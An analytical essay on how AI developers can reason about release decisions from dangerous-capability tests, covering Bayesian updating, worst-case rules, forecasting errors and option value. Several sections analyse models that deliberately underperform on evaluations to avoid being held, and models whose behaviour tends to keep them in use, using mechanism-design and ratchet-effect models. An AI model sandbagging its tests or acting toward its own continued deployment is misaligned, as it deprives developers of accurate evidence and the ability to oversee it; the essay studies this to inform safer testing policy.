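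Without the test, the developer would choose restricted release, which is worth 5.5 at a prior of 10%. With the test, it gets an average of 6.2. The test is therefore worth running if its expense and any delay together reduce the payoff by less than 0.7. A perfect test would be worth 3.5.

The decisions depend on the prior as well as on the result:

| Prior | After a reassuring result | After a worrying result |
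|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1%: full release | 8.3%: restricted release |
| 5% | 0.6%: full release | 32%: restricted release |
| 10% | 1.2%: full release | 50%: hold |
| 20% | 2.7%: restricted release | 69%: hold |

A developer would fully release the model after a reassuring result and hold it after a worrying one only if its prior were between about 8.9% and 12.9%. That range is about 4 percentage points wide, and a developer's prior could easily be off by more than that.

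Suppose the developer has a range of priors from 1% to 10% and updates each of them. A reassuring result gives a new range of 0.1% to 1.2%, and full release is best across that whole range. A worrying result gives a range of 8.3% to 50%, and under maxmin expected utility the developer then holds the model. Holding is better than restricted release by 0.5 if the right figure is 50%, but worse by 5.75 if it is 8.3%. The worrying result makes the developer more cautious, but it also leaves the developer less certain because the range is now much wider.

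The test's accuracy matters in the same way. The two error rates can differ, and under-elicitation makes missed abilities more likely. If the false alarm rate stays at 10% but the test misses more than about 13% of the models above the threshold, a reassuring result no longer justifies full release. At a miss rate of 30%, a model with a reassuring result still has a 3.6% probability of being above the threshold, so the developer restricts it.

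To measure the miss rate, the developer needs cases where it knows the truth independently of the test. Experimenters can create some by hiding an ability in a model, as Taylor and colleagues did with passwords. Better tools provide others when they reveal an ability in an old model. Neither source gives a reliable rate for a new model with new abilities. Running the test again doesn't solve the problem either. Two independent reassuring results would lower the probability that the model has the ability from 10% to 0.14%, but the second result adds little if the evaluators used the same inadequate tools both times.

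### A formal model of dangerous-capability testing

The calculation above uses a single miss rate. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which the miss rate depends on how dangerous the AI system is and where evaluators have concentrated their tests.

They place all dangers on a single scale, y. The AI system has a true level on that scale, y_t, which the evaluators do not know. A function r(y), the test sensitivity, describes how good the tests are at detecting danger around each level. The estimate, ŷ, is the highest level that any test detects. Bova and colleagues also assume that tests for dangers beyond the system's true level always come back negative, so there are no false positives. The probability that the estimate is no higher than some level x is then

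P(ŷ ≤ x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to y_t

The estimate is at or below x only if every test between x and the true level, y_t, misses. More sensitive testing in that interval makes this less likely. If the sensitivity is a constant k, the probability is exp(−k(y_t − x)), and when the true level is far above the bottom of the scale, the estimate falls short of it by about 1/k on average. The estimate can't exceed the true level in this model, so any error is an underestimate.

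Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a danger scale from 0 to 10, a threshold at 5, and two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. Their results correspond to constant sensitivities of 2 and 0.5. If AI systems become more dangerous by one unit per period, evaluators using the more sensitive tests take an average of 0.5 periods to detect that systems have crossed the threshold. Evaluators using the less sensitive tests take an average of 1.5 periods, and there is about an 8% chance that they still haven't detected it when systems reach 10.

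Next, they suppose that evaluators lack the resources to test well for dangers above 6, so sensitivity there falls to 0.1. The chance of missing the crossing with the weaker set becomes exp(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)), or about 41%. With the stronger set it is about 9%, because its tests still work well just above the threshold. If the threshold is above the point where good testing stops, the chance of missing the crossing exceeds 80% with either set.

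These figures describe a system that has reached 10. A system only half a unit above the threshold is much easier to miss. By the same formula, the chance of missing it is 37% with the stronger set and 78% with the weaker one. With a 37% miss rate, a prior of 10% and the earlier false alarm rate, a reassuring result would leave a 4.4% probability that the system is above the threshold, which calls for restricted release. This is one argument for a safety margin below the threshold. However, tests most often miss systems barely above the threshold, which are probably less harmful than those far above it.

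Based on the simulations, Bova and colleagues also recommend that evaluators divide a fixed budget between testing for dangers close to the current estimate and testing around a distant threshold. The shortfall grows if evaluators test only near the current estimate, because each estimate that is too low leads them to aim the next tests too low. If they test only around the distant threshold, they miss the trend towards it and may cut their spending because nothing seems to be happening. Bova and colleagues also describe how competition could undermine testing. Generous early funding makes the estimates accurate for a while, but when companies then cut back, the error grows just as people have come to trust the results.

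The model shows how testing can fail, but a developer cannot use it to estimate how likely failure is. Bova and colleagues looked at real evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and found it difficult to infer a test's sensitivity from either. They expect their assumptions not to hold in practice. The assumption of no false positives is especially doubtful after Sol, because counting its cheating attempts as successes could make the estimate of its capability too high.

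### Where a prior could come from

A developer can defend its prior if the prior is calibrated, meaning that events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. The most direct source for such a prior is the previous model. METR had judged that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to pose risks from automated AI research or from models that copy themselves and operate outside human control. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR found no changes in its design or training that seemed critical to those risks, and expected a modest improvement. The measured 50% time horizon was 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, which was in line with the trend.

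That approach has worked less well for some later models. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 both performed significantly above his expectations. He did not consider this very strong evidence alone, since some models will be larger jumps than others. But Opus 4.6 exceeded his expectations again, even after he had taken the earlier results into account. Random forecasting errors should go in both directions, so repeated surprises in the same direction suggest a flaw in the method.

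A trend across many models uses more data than a comparison with a single predecessor. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to account for uncertainty about how long humans take on each task. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less stable, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual variation between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The data are therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of any one model's capability, which a developer needs to know to compare that model with a fixed threshold.

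Equal steps on the trend line also do not always represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimates the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a constant relation between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI. It finds that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

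### How forecasts have fared

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, published a trend-based forecast in January 2026. The longest 50% time horizon was about 5 hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She chose a median of 24 hours in case progress had sped up, and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* explains why, within two months, she thought this forecast was much too low. Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and it solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year. The evidence was noisy, with a confidence interval for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had.

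Another trend forecast, of how long a task a model can do without first writing out any reasoning, was off by a wider margin. Using data up to April 2026, the forecasters expected this time horizon to be over 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts it at probably 15 to 40 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, although Astra did so well on the tasks that a confident estimate was difficult.

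Expert panels have also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. In late 2025 it asked them to predict the best score in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14%, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that there were only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones, which makes the advance look smaller than the percentages imply. But the institute had previously found that both groups underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY.

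In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year, starting from 1.5 hours. Their median forecasts, given in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, were 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours respectively. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos. That was slightly short of the experts' figure, but more than seven months remained. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original chart. At that rate, the horizon would have passed 6 hours by early September.

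One explanation for these errors is that the trend changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures began to rise faster around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, so forecasters who relied heavily on earlier years would have expected too little progress. Progress may have accelerated again. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR spent several weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and estimated that progress there since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before on Anthropic's own index (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

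That finding is uncertain. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the contrast. The index also covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and models may be improving more slowly on other tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR's November 2026 update included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

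Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from benchmarks greatly overestimate what AI does in real research. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google, and finds that the length of real tasks that AI completed at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would suggest. A forecaster can underestimate benchmark scores and still overestimate how well AI does practical work. Since capability thresholds concern real harm, a developer should not simply raise its prior by the amount that experts underestimated test scores.

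Even a forecast about a real-world event can be hard to score. Cotra predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, she says she decided in the summer that this prediction was clearly wrong, then looked more closely and found the case more ambiguous. A forecast that a model will be "above the threshold" is at least as hard to settle, because it depends on what somebody could have done with the model.

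These cases are too few, and too closely related, to show how well calibrated anyone is. One burst of progress can make many forecasts wrong at once, and people are more likely to write about a surprise than about a forecast that came true. A longer record would help only with some decisions. If 100 models each had a 1% chance of being above a threshold, the chance that at most one was above it would be 74%, and if each had a 2% chance, it would still be 40%. So even 100 cases could easily fail to show whether the true chance for a developer's models was above or below the 1.6% cut-off. Ten cases would usually distinguish 2% from 40%, but both lead to restricted release in the payoff table.

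## When the model can hide what it can do

So far, the miss rate (how often capable models get a reassuring result) has been a fixed property of the test, which a developer could try to estimate from models whose abilities it already knew. If a model can underperform on purpose, the miss rate may depend on what the developer does with the result, so past cases become a poor guide once the developer changes its policy.

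### Uncertainty with and without an opponent

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris distinguishes two reasons for expecting a bad outcome that he thinks people often confuse. One is that somebody or something is optimising against you. The other is that most possibilities are bad, even though nothing is selecting the bad ones.

His example of the first is a hostile AI system whose proposed actions go to a team of ten smart people, who check them for hidden dangers. Even if only a tiny share of all possible actions would be disastrous, that offers little protection, because the system is searching for the ones that the team will miss. His example of the second is the training process, which adjusts a model's weights but isn't aimed at producing a dangerous model. If half of the models that training might produce were safe, the developer would have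 about a 50% chance of getting a safe one.

If there is no opponent, people who disagree about whether a scenario is far-fetched can argue about how common it is. Showing that the scenario is rare is not enough to dismiss it when there is an opponent, because the objector has to show that nothing is selecting for it or that an opponent could not find a way to bring it about.

A developer faces both kinds of uncertainty. It makes sense to assign a probability to a model's capability, because training produces that capability regardless of the release decision. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the test score if the model's behaviour depends on what the score will lead to. Even sandbagging can be a natural error, though. If shallow safety training has accidentally taught a model not to show a skill, the skill will stay hidden whatever the developer plans to do with the result, and the developer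 can treat this as part of the miss rate. The model is an opponent only if its performance responds to the consequences. Saying that such a model "prefers" release means here only that its behaviour tends to bring release about.

Shlegeris also argues that worst-case assumptions can make sense even if you don't expect the worst. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, because a method that stays private under that assumption also works in easier conditions. This is a good argument for designing safeguards to withstand a strong attacker. It applies less well to the release decision, because the most cautious option is to hold the model, and holding one that is below the threshold gives up 10 in the payoff table.

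### The minimax theorem

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. Suppose an opponent could set p, the probability that the model is above the threshold, and wanted the developer to do as badly as possible. The minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928, says that if the developer may also choose by lottery between its options, then

max over a of min over p of EU(a, p) = min over p of max over a of EU(a, p)

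On the left, the developer commits to a choice or lottery a, and the opponent then picks the most damaging p. On the right, the opponent commits to p first, and the developer responds with its best option. The two values are equal, so the developer does no worse by committing first. The p that solves the right-hand side is called the least favourable prior, because the developer's best response does worst under it. The worst-case choice is always among the best choices for a Bayesian who holds that prior.

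In the payoff table, the developer's best expected utility falls from 10 at p = 0% to 0 at p = 47% and stays there for higher values of p, so every p from 47% upwards is least favourable. A Bayesian with a p above 47% holds the model, as a maximin developer does. If the opponent could only choose p between 1% and 10%, the least favourable prior would be 10%, and both would choose restricted release.

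Regret shows why the theorem has to allow lotteries. Among single options, restricted release had the smallest maximum regret, at 8. A developer who restricts with probability two thirds and holds with probability one third has an expected regret of 5.3 in either column. The least favourable prior is again 47%. At that prior, restricting and holding tie, and a Bayesian also expects a regret of 5.3. The lottery is better by this measure, but a developer would struggle to defend a release decision made at random.

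In *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, Grünwald and Dawid (2004) extend the result to a wide range of decision problems and sets of priors. They define the generalised entropy of a prior as the smallest loss someone could expect if they knew that prior to be correct. The least favourable prior is the one with the most entropy, so the worst-case developer acts as though the correct prior were the one that would leave it with the largest expected loss even if it knew that prior. Grünwald and Dawid neither recommend nor criticise this approach, and they note that minimax methods have problems of their own.

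The theorem gives the worst-case developer a prior, but it doesn't show that the prior is accurate. The developer's opponent is "Nature", which doesn't respond to the developer's choices. If the evidence supports a p of 10%, those choices don't raise it to 47%. A least favourable prior predicts events only when a real opponent controls the probability. A model that hides its abilities doesn't fully meet that condition, because it controls its score but not its capability.

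### What a model can prove

A model can score lower than its ability allows, but it can't score higher unless it cheats. The economist Roger Myerson illustrated this by noting that a good pianist can play badly on purpose, but a bad pianist cannot play well.

*Probabilistic Verification in Mechanism Design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2019) models testing under the same assumption and cites Myerson's pianist. A principal gives an agent a pass-fail test, and the agent privately decides whether to try. An agent who tries passes with a probability that depends on their type. An agent who doesn't try always fails, and the principal cannot distinguish this from a failure by an agent who tried. Choosing not to try doesn't itself reduce the agent's payoff.

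In the simplest example, the principal has one desirable good to give away. Strong agents always pass a test if they try, and weak agents always fail. The principal can give the good to strong agents alone by rewarding a pass. But it cannot give the good to weak agents alone, because if it rewards failure, strong agents will fail on purpose. A developer that releases models with low scores on a dangerous-capability test has this second problem if the models prefer to be released, because it is rewarding failure.

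The difficulty arises because agents can fail the test deliberately without being noticed. If they could only skip it openly, the principal could refuse the good to anyone who skipped it, and could then reward honest failure. To do the same, a developer would need reliable evidence that a model was trying. Researchers have shown that models can underperform deliberately, and developers cannot reliably detect when they do.

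Barnett and Thiergart write that if a model recognises a hacking test and performs badly on purpose, its developer could adopt security measures that are too weak, leaving it exposed when the model later uses its full ability.

### When silence is suspicious

Economists have studied a related problem in which the informed party cannot lie but can keep quiet. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of apples in closed boxes that hold between 0 and 100. The seller knows the number and can state it, and buyers can check any statement afterwards at no cost. If the seller says a box contains at least six apples, buyers should conclude it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and earned more. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty. The seller therefore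 states the true number.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains the same "unraveling" argument from the top down. The firm with the best news discloses it, so silence shows that a firm doesn't have the best news. The firm with the second-best news then has a reason to disclose, and so on until every firm has disclosed.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves a general version of this for a salesman who can conceal data about a product but cannot misreport them. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he never has to accept a lower estimate from buyers than full disclosure would produce. But buyers who understand his strategy cannot overestimate the product on average. Their estimate therefore always matches the full-disclosure estimate. They reach it through what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything the salesman withholds is as unfavourable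 as possible.

Worst-case and Bayesian reasoning agree here too. Buyers who assume that an unlabelled box is empty are drawing the correct inference from how sellers behave, rather than being cautious. A developer might therefore think that it should treat every low score as a sign that the model is as capable as it plausibly could be.

That inference fails for AI models. A seller with many apples gains by showing them, but the models that would gain from proof are those with little dangerous ability, and they cannot prove this by performing tasks. Suppose instead that buyers paid more for emptier boxes, and that sellers could take out some apples to show them but could not let anyone look inside. Every seller would show none, so buyers would learn nothing and should keep their original estimate of the average box. They would be wrong to assume that every box was full, since sellers with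 empty boxes would also have nothing to show. Likewise, if every model would score low whatever its ability, a low score leaves a prior of 10% at 10%. A Bayesian developer would then restrict the model, as it would without a test.

Milgrom's argument also requires that buyers can tell when the seller is withholding information. If they can take in only a limited number of facts, the seller reports the most favourable ones, and buyers assume the rest are no better than the worst one he reported. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, unraveling fails when buyers do not know whether the seller is informed, because a silent seller may be ignorant. A model may also lack accurate information about its own abilities.

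Disclosure theory applies more directly to a developer that reports test results to a regulator. A developer with reassuring results can publish them, so a regulator has reason to suspect one that publishes nothing. That suspicion should be weaker if the developer may never have run the test. A developer can also only disclose the score it obtained, which may understate what the model can do.

*Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) puts these situations into a common framework, in which the messages an agent can send depend on the agent's true type. With apples, each seller can make only true statements. With ability, strong types can send every message that weak types can, but not the reverse. Green and Laffont work out when the revelation principle holds in this framework. The principle says that any outcome a principal can achieve can also be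 achieved by a scheme that gives agents no reason to misreport their type. Ball and Kattwinkel generalise this approach to imperfect tests, in which one type can pass as another only some of the time.

### A test that some models fail on purpose

The test that gives the right answer nine times in ten can be extended to include sandbagging. Let s be the share of above-threshold models that underperform on purpose and always get a reassuring result. The rest try their best and still get a reassuring result one time in ten. The miss rate rises from 10% to 0.1 + 0.9s, and Bayes' rule gives

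P(above | reassuring) = p(0.1 + 0.9s) ÷ [p(0.1 + 0.9s) + 0.9(1 − p)]

With a prior of 10%, this probability reaches the 1.6% cut-off when s is 3.7%. Above that share, a reassuring result no longer justifies full release.

Suppose 20% of the models above the threshold underperform on purpose. In 1,000 cases, the developer should expect 20 of the 100 models above the threshold to get a reassuring result this way, another 8 to get one by mistake, and 72 to get a worrying result. The 900 models below the threshold produce 810 reassuring results and 90 false alarms, as before. The probability that a model is above the threshold is therefore 28 in 838, or 3.3%, after a reassuring result and 72 in 162, or 44%, after a worrying one. At either probability, the developer should choose restricted release, which it would have chosen without the test.

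| Share that underperforms on purpose | After a reassuring result | After a worrying result | Average gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2%: full release | 50%: hold | 0.70 |
| 3% | 1.5%: full release | 49%: hold | 0.19 |
| 5% | 1.8%: restricted release | 49%: hold | 0.05 |
| 20% | 3.3%: restricted release | 44%: restricted release | 0 |

The test stops affecting the decision once s reaches 12.5%, but it loses most of its value well before then. When the model doesn't hide its capabilities, the test adds 0.7, of which 0.61 comes from allowing full release after a reassuring result and only 0.09 from holding the model after a worrying one. A developer that acts on high scores but disregards low ones therefore keeps very little of the benefit.

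A worrying result becomes slightly weaker evidence of capability as s rises, because fewer capable models produce one and false alarms make up more of the total. This assumes that models below the threshold always try their best. If they underperform as often as capable models do, they also produce fewer false alarms, and the probability after a worrying result stays at 50%. The developer would then still hold the model after such a result, although at a share of 20% the test would add only 0.07. The cut-off for full release rises only from 3.7% to 3.8%.

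For a single model, s is the probability that it would underperform on purpose if it were above the threshold. A developer with a prior of 10% therefore has to be more than 96% confident that such a model would try its best before relying on a reassuring result. The requirement is looser with a lower prior. With a prior of 5%, the developer can release the model fully after a reassuring result if s is below about 20%.

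Mistakenly assuming that a model is honest can be worse than not testing it. A developer that releases the model fully after a reassuring result and holds it back after a worrying one gets an average of 6.2 − 17.1s, where s is the share of capable models that underperform on the test. This average falls below the 5.5 available without a test once s passes 4.1%. It is 2.8 when s is 20% and −10.9 when every capable model underperforms.

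### The worst case for each uncertainty

The developer can use a prior for capability and a worst-case assumption for hiding. Suppose it has good grounds for a 10% prior that the model is capable but no idea what s is. It can then look for the policy with the best worst case over s. Restricting the model regardless of the result is worth 5.5 for every s. Restricting after a reassuring result and holding after a worrying one can be worth as little as 4.87, which happens when every capable model underperforms. Policies that allow full release after a reassuring result can do far worse. The developer therefore restricts the model regardless of the result.

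A developer that also applied maximin to capability would hold back the model. Both developers are equally pessimistic about hiding, but the first still uses what it knows about capability. Its approach follows Shlegeris's distinction between a training process, which has no stake in the outcome, and a model, which may have one. The prior matters more under this approach because the developer can no longer use the test to correct it. If the 10% prior came largely from earlier models' test scores, and those models were also hiding their abilities, the developer would need a wider range of priors.

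Planning for the worst value of s may still be too pessimistic. A worst-case developer treats a 5% chance of deliberate underperformance the same as certainty unless it can rule out the higher figure. A Bayesian can use the average value of s, because the miss rate rises linearly with s. For example, suppose a developer thinks there is a 98% chance that s is zero and a 2% chance that every capable model hides its abilities. Its average s is 2%, and it can still release the model fully after a reassuring result. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that every capable model hides its abilities, it should restrict the model.

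### When interests partly coincide

The minimax theorem assumes that the two sides' interests are directly opposed. If they partly coincide, the model's preferred outcome may not be the developer's worst one, so the developer can no longer predict what the model will do by assuming the worst.

Suppose a model's behaviour tends to keep it in use over the long term. If the model is above the threshold, a full release would probably lead to a disaster and a quick withdrawal, so its behaviour would favour restricted release over full release, and full release over being held. If the developer fully releases models after a reassuring result and holds them after a worrying one, this model will underperform to avoid being held.

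The developer could instead promise to restrict models after a worrying result. The model would then get restricted release nine times in ten if it tried its best, and full release every time if it underperformed. It prefers restricted release, so it has no reason to hide what it can do. If every capable model had this preference, the policy would be worth 6.11 on average, only 0.09 less than the original policy with honest models and 0.61 more than ignoring the test. A developer that treated these models as pure opponents would give up that 0.61.

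The promise would not work against a model whose interests are directly opposed to the developer's. Such a model prefers full release above all and underperforms on the test under either policy. The softer policy is better than ignoring the test only if such models make up less than 3.7% of those above the threshold. So the developer needs to know something about a model's motives before using the test to learn about its ability.

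### The ratchet effect

The softer policy also gives the developer a reason to break its promise to restrict rather than hold. After a worrying result from an honest model, there is a 50% chance that the model is above the threshold, so holding is 0.5 better than restricting. A model whose behaviour anticipated this would hide its capabilities despite the softer policy.

Economists call a version of this problem the ratchet effect. When workers or firms show that they can produce more, managers or planners raise their targets, which gives workers and firms a reason to hide some of their ability. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) models this with a central planner and a firm over two periods. The firm knows whether its productivity is high or low, but the planner knows only the probability of each. The planner offers a payment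 scheme, observes the firm's output, and then offers a new scheme for the second period.

A highly productive firm earns more profit when the planner thinks low productivity is more likely, because the planner then offers a larger bonus per unit to give a less productive firm more reason to produce. The productive firm therefore has an incentive to produce less in the first period and pass as unproductive. Freixas and colleagues assume that the planner cannot commit in advance to how it will revise the scheme, which they consider more realistic than earlier models. In their equilibrium, the firm may hide or reveal its productivity. To get the firm to reveal it, the planner may have to offer a first-period scheme that would be a poor choice if there were no second period. Freixas and colleagues expect that this scheme would typically have a higher bonus.

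Tirole and Laffont (1988) study a similar two-period relationship in which an agent's performance depends on its ability and on effort the principal cannot see. The principal updates its beliefs about the agent by Bayes' rule before setting terms for the second period. Good updating gives a capable agent a reason to hide its ability, because the more the principal learns from performance and acts on it, the more the agent has to lose by performing well.

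The comparison with AI testing has limits. A firm that holds back production loses income today, so the planner can offer it enough to make hiding unattractive. In Ball and Kattwinkel's model of testing, the agent loses nothing by failing on purpose. To induce honest effort from an AI model with a similar offer, a developer would have to know what the model's behaviour aims at and be able to provide it safely.

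Promises may be easier to keep when others are watching. Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei (2024) consider a principal with several agents, who can all see when the principal breaks a promise and then reveal nothing more. If everyone is patient enough, the agents either never reveal their information or reveal all of it, one agent after another. The best contracts give an agent strong incentives when it first reveals its type and weaker ones over time. A developer could benefit from the same mechanism only if later models' behaviour depended on how the developer had treated earlier ones.

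### Using the result or ignoring it

A release policy that responds to test results gives some models an incentive to underperform. The developer can remove that incentive by making the same decision whatever the score, but then the test doesn't inform the release decision. Ball and Kattwinkel use the same idea in a proof. Wherever a scheme would have an agent fail on purpose, the principal can instead tell the agent to try and then treat a pass as a failure. The agent loses nothing by trying, and the principal's decision doesn't change.

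A developer that promises to ignore the result may also be tempted to break that promise. If models have no reason to hide their abilities, their scores become informative again, and the developer could do better by using them. If it breaks its promise and holds a model because of an honest but worrying result, it gains 0.5 that time but restores the motive to hide for any model whose behaviour takes the change into account. The developer could still use the scores for decisions that do not affect what a model's behaviour aims at, such as forecasting its successor's abilities. However, it would need to be confident about that aim, which is hard when the model may be hiding something.

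A developer with a prior of 10% loses 0.7 by ignoring an honest test, while one with a prior of 5% loses about 1.7. At the lower prior, a reassuring result leaves only a 0.6% chance that the model is above the threshold, instead of 1.2%, which raises the advantage of full release over restricted release from about 0.7 to 1.9. The developer with the lower prior therefore has a stronger case for using the result, because it loses more by ignoring the test and can tolerate a larger share of models that underperform on purpose. This holds only if the developer did not arrive at the 5% by trusting the scores of earlier models that were also hiding their abilities.

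## Further training and repeated decisions

A finished model has the same capabilities whether or not its developer releases it. Further training changes those capabilities, so test results for the old version may not apply to the new one. The developer has to approve the training before it can test the resulting model, so it must rely on a forecast of its capabilities.

If the developer keeps a copy of the old weights, it can still release the old model after a disappointing training run. But it cannot undo harm the new model causes during training, or make its researchers forget what they have learnt about building such models. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) assume in *Robust Technology Regulation* that research is irreversible, because people who have learnt to build bombs will always know how.

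The payoff table can also cover training. Suppose the present model has a 1% chance of being above the threshold, so full release is worth 8. Further training would double the benefits of any release, leave the possible harms unchanged, and raise the chance of being above the threshold to 10%. Full release of the new model would be worth 20 − 200 × 0.1 = 0, and restricted release 14 − 15 × 0.1 = 12.5. Training followed by restricted release therefore looks better than full release of the present model by 4.5.

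But a model above the threshold might do the full 200 of harm before anyone releases it. If r is the chance that such a model does so, training has an expected loss of 0.1 × 200 × r, or 20r, and is worthwhile only if r is below 22.5%. Restrictions on release do not reduce this loss. A maximin developer would not train the model unless it could rule out this harm.

### Option value

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a similar problem, whether to build on wild land. If people may later learn that the land is worth more in its natural state, building now gives up the chance to act on that knowledge. The value of keeping that chance, called option value, can justify waiting even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

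A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them. If the model has a 1% chance of being above the threshold, publishing looks like the best choice, with a value of 8. But if the developer first ran the test that gives the right answer nine times in ten, it would release the model fully after a reassuring result and restrict it after a worrying one, which is worth 9.34 on average. Waiting for the test therefore adds 1.34, and the developer should publish at once only if the delay would lose more than that.

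This argument for waiting depends on the developer learning something while it waits. If the evidence comes only from use, the prospect of learning is a reason to start sooner. Suppose the value of a release accrues in two equal stages, and a first stage of restricted release gives the developer as much information as the nine-in-ten test. At a prior of 50%, restricted release over both stages is worth −0.5, so a developer that expected to learn nothing would hold the model. A single restricted stage loses only 0.25. Half the time, the evidence from that stage is reassuring, the probability falls to 10%, and a second restricted stage is worth 2.75. Otherwise, the developer withdraws the model. The plan is worth about 1.1 overall. Starting with a restricted stage is better than holding the model at any prior up to about 60%, compared with 47% when there is nothing to learn.

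A staged release has this advantage only if the developer can withdraw the model and harm in the first stage stays in proportion to that stage's length. Otherwise, one early disaster could do as much damage as a full release.

### What a test is worth under each rule

For a Bayesian, the value of a test is the average payoff from choosing after each result, minus the payoff from choosing now:

Value of a test = sum over results of P(result) × best expected utility after that result − best expected utility without the test

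At a prior of 10%, this gives the 0.7 from the earlier example, which is the difference between 6.2 with the nine-in-ten test and 5.5 without it. A free test never has negative value for a Bayesian, who can ignore the result. Its value can be zero, as when 20% of the models above the threshold underperform on purpose and the developer restricts the model whatever the result.

A maximin developer assigns zero value to the same test, even if every model performs as well as it can, because the developer holds the model back whatever the result. This would be true even if the test were 99.99% accurate.

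A pure worst-case rule can prevent a developer from learning whether its models are safe. The developer has no reason to run a test that cannot change its decision, and it never begins the restricted release that would supply evidence from use. As a result, it may withhold safe models indefinitely.

Other cautious rules don't have this problem to the same degree. Under minimax regret, the developer could restrict after a reassuring result and hold after a worrying one. Its largest expected regret would then be 3.7, compared with 8 if it restricted the model without a test. Under maxmin expected utility with priors ranging from 1% to 10%, the test is worth 0.7, the same as for a Bayesian with a prior of 10%. This is because every plan the developer would seriously consider does worst at the top of the range.

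### Reversed plans and refused information

When different options do worst under different priors, a person who follows maxmin expected utility may make a plan, receive information and no longer want to carry the plan out. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that such behaviour counts against the idea that ambiguity aversion is rational (*The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, 2008, a draft of an article published in 2009).

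One of their examples uses an urn with three colours. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (Siniscalchi, 2009) replies with a version in which 30 balls are black and 60 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone can bet on "black or yellow" or on "red or yellow", and a winning bet pays 10. "Red or yellow" wins with a probability of exactly two thirds, so it is worth 6.67. "Black or yellow" could be worth as little as 3.33, if there are no yellow balls. The person prefers "red or yellow".

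Suppose the person will learn whether the ball is yellow before choosing. If it is yellow, both bets win. If it isn't, the person updates every prior in the set, and the chance of black is now between one third and 1, while the chance of red is between 0 and two thirds. Betting on black is then worth at least 3.33 and betting on red might be worth nothing, so the person switches to black. Someone who foresees the switch would rather choose before learning anything, and would give up as much as 3.33 to do so.

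A developer could face the same problem. Suppose it is confident that a model has a 1% chance of being above the threshold, and plans to release it fully. An evaluator offers to test the model for free by asking it to attempt a dangerous task. Half of the models below the threshold refuse, but among models above it, the share that refuse could be from 10% to 90%. If the model refuses, the probability that it is above the threshold is between 0.2% and 1.8%. If it attempts the task, the range is the same.

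Since 1.8% is above the 1.6% cut-off, a developer that plans for the top of the range will restrict the model whatever the test shows. Before the test, it rates restriction 1.15 worse than full release, so it prefers not to run the test. A Bayesian who put the share of refusals among capable models at 50% would treat the result as uninformative and release the model either way.

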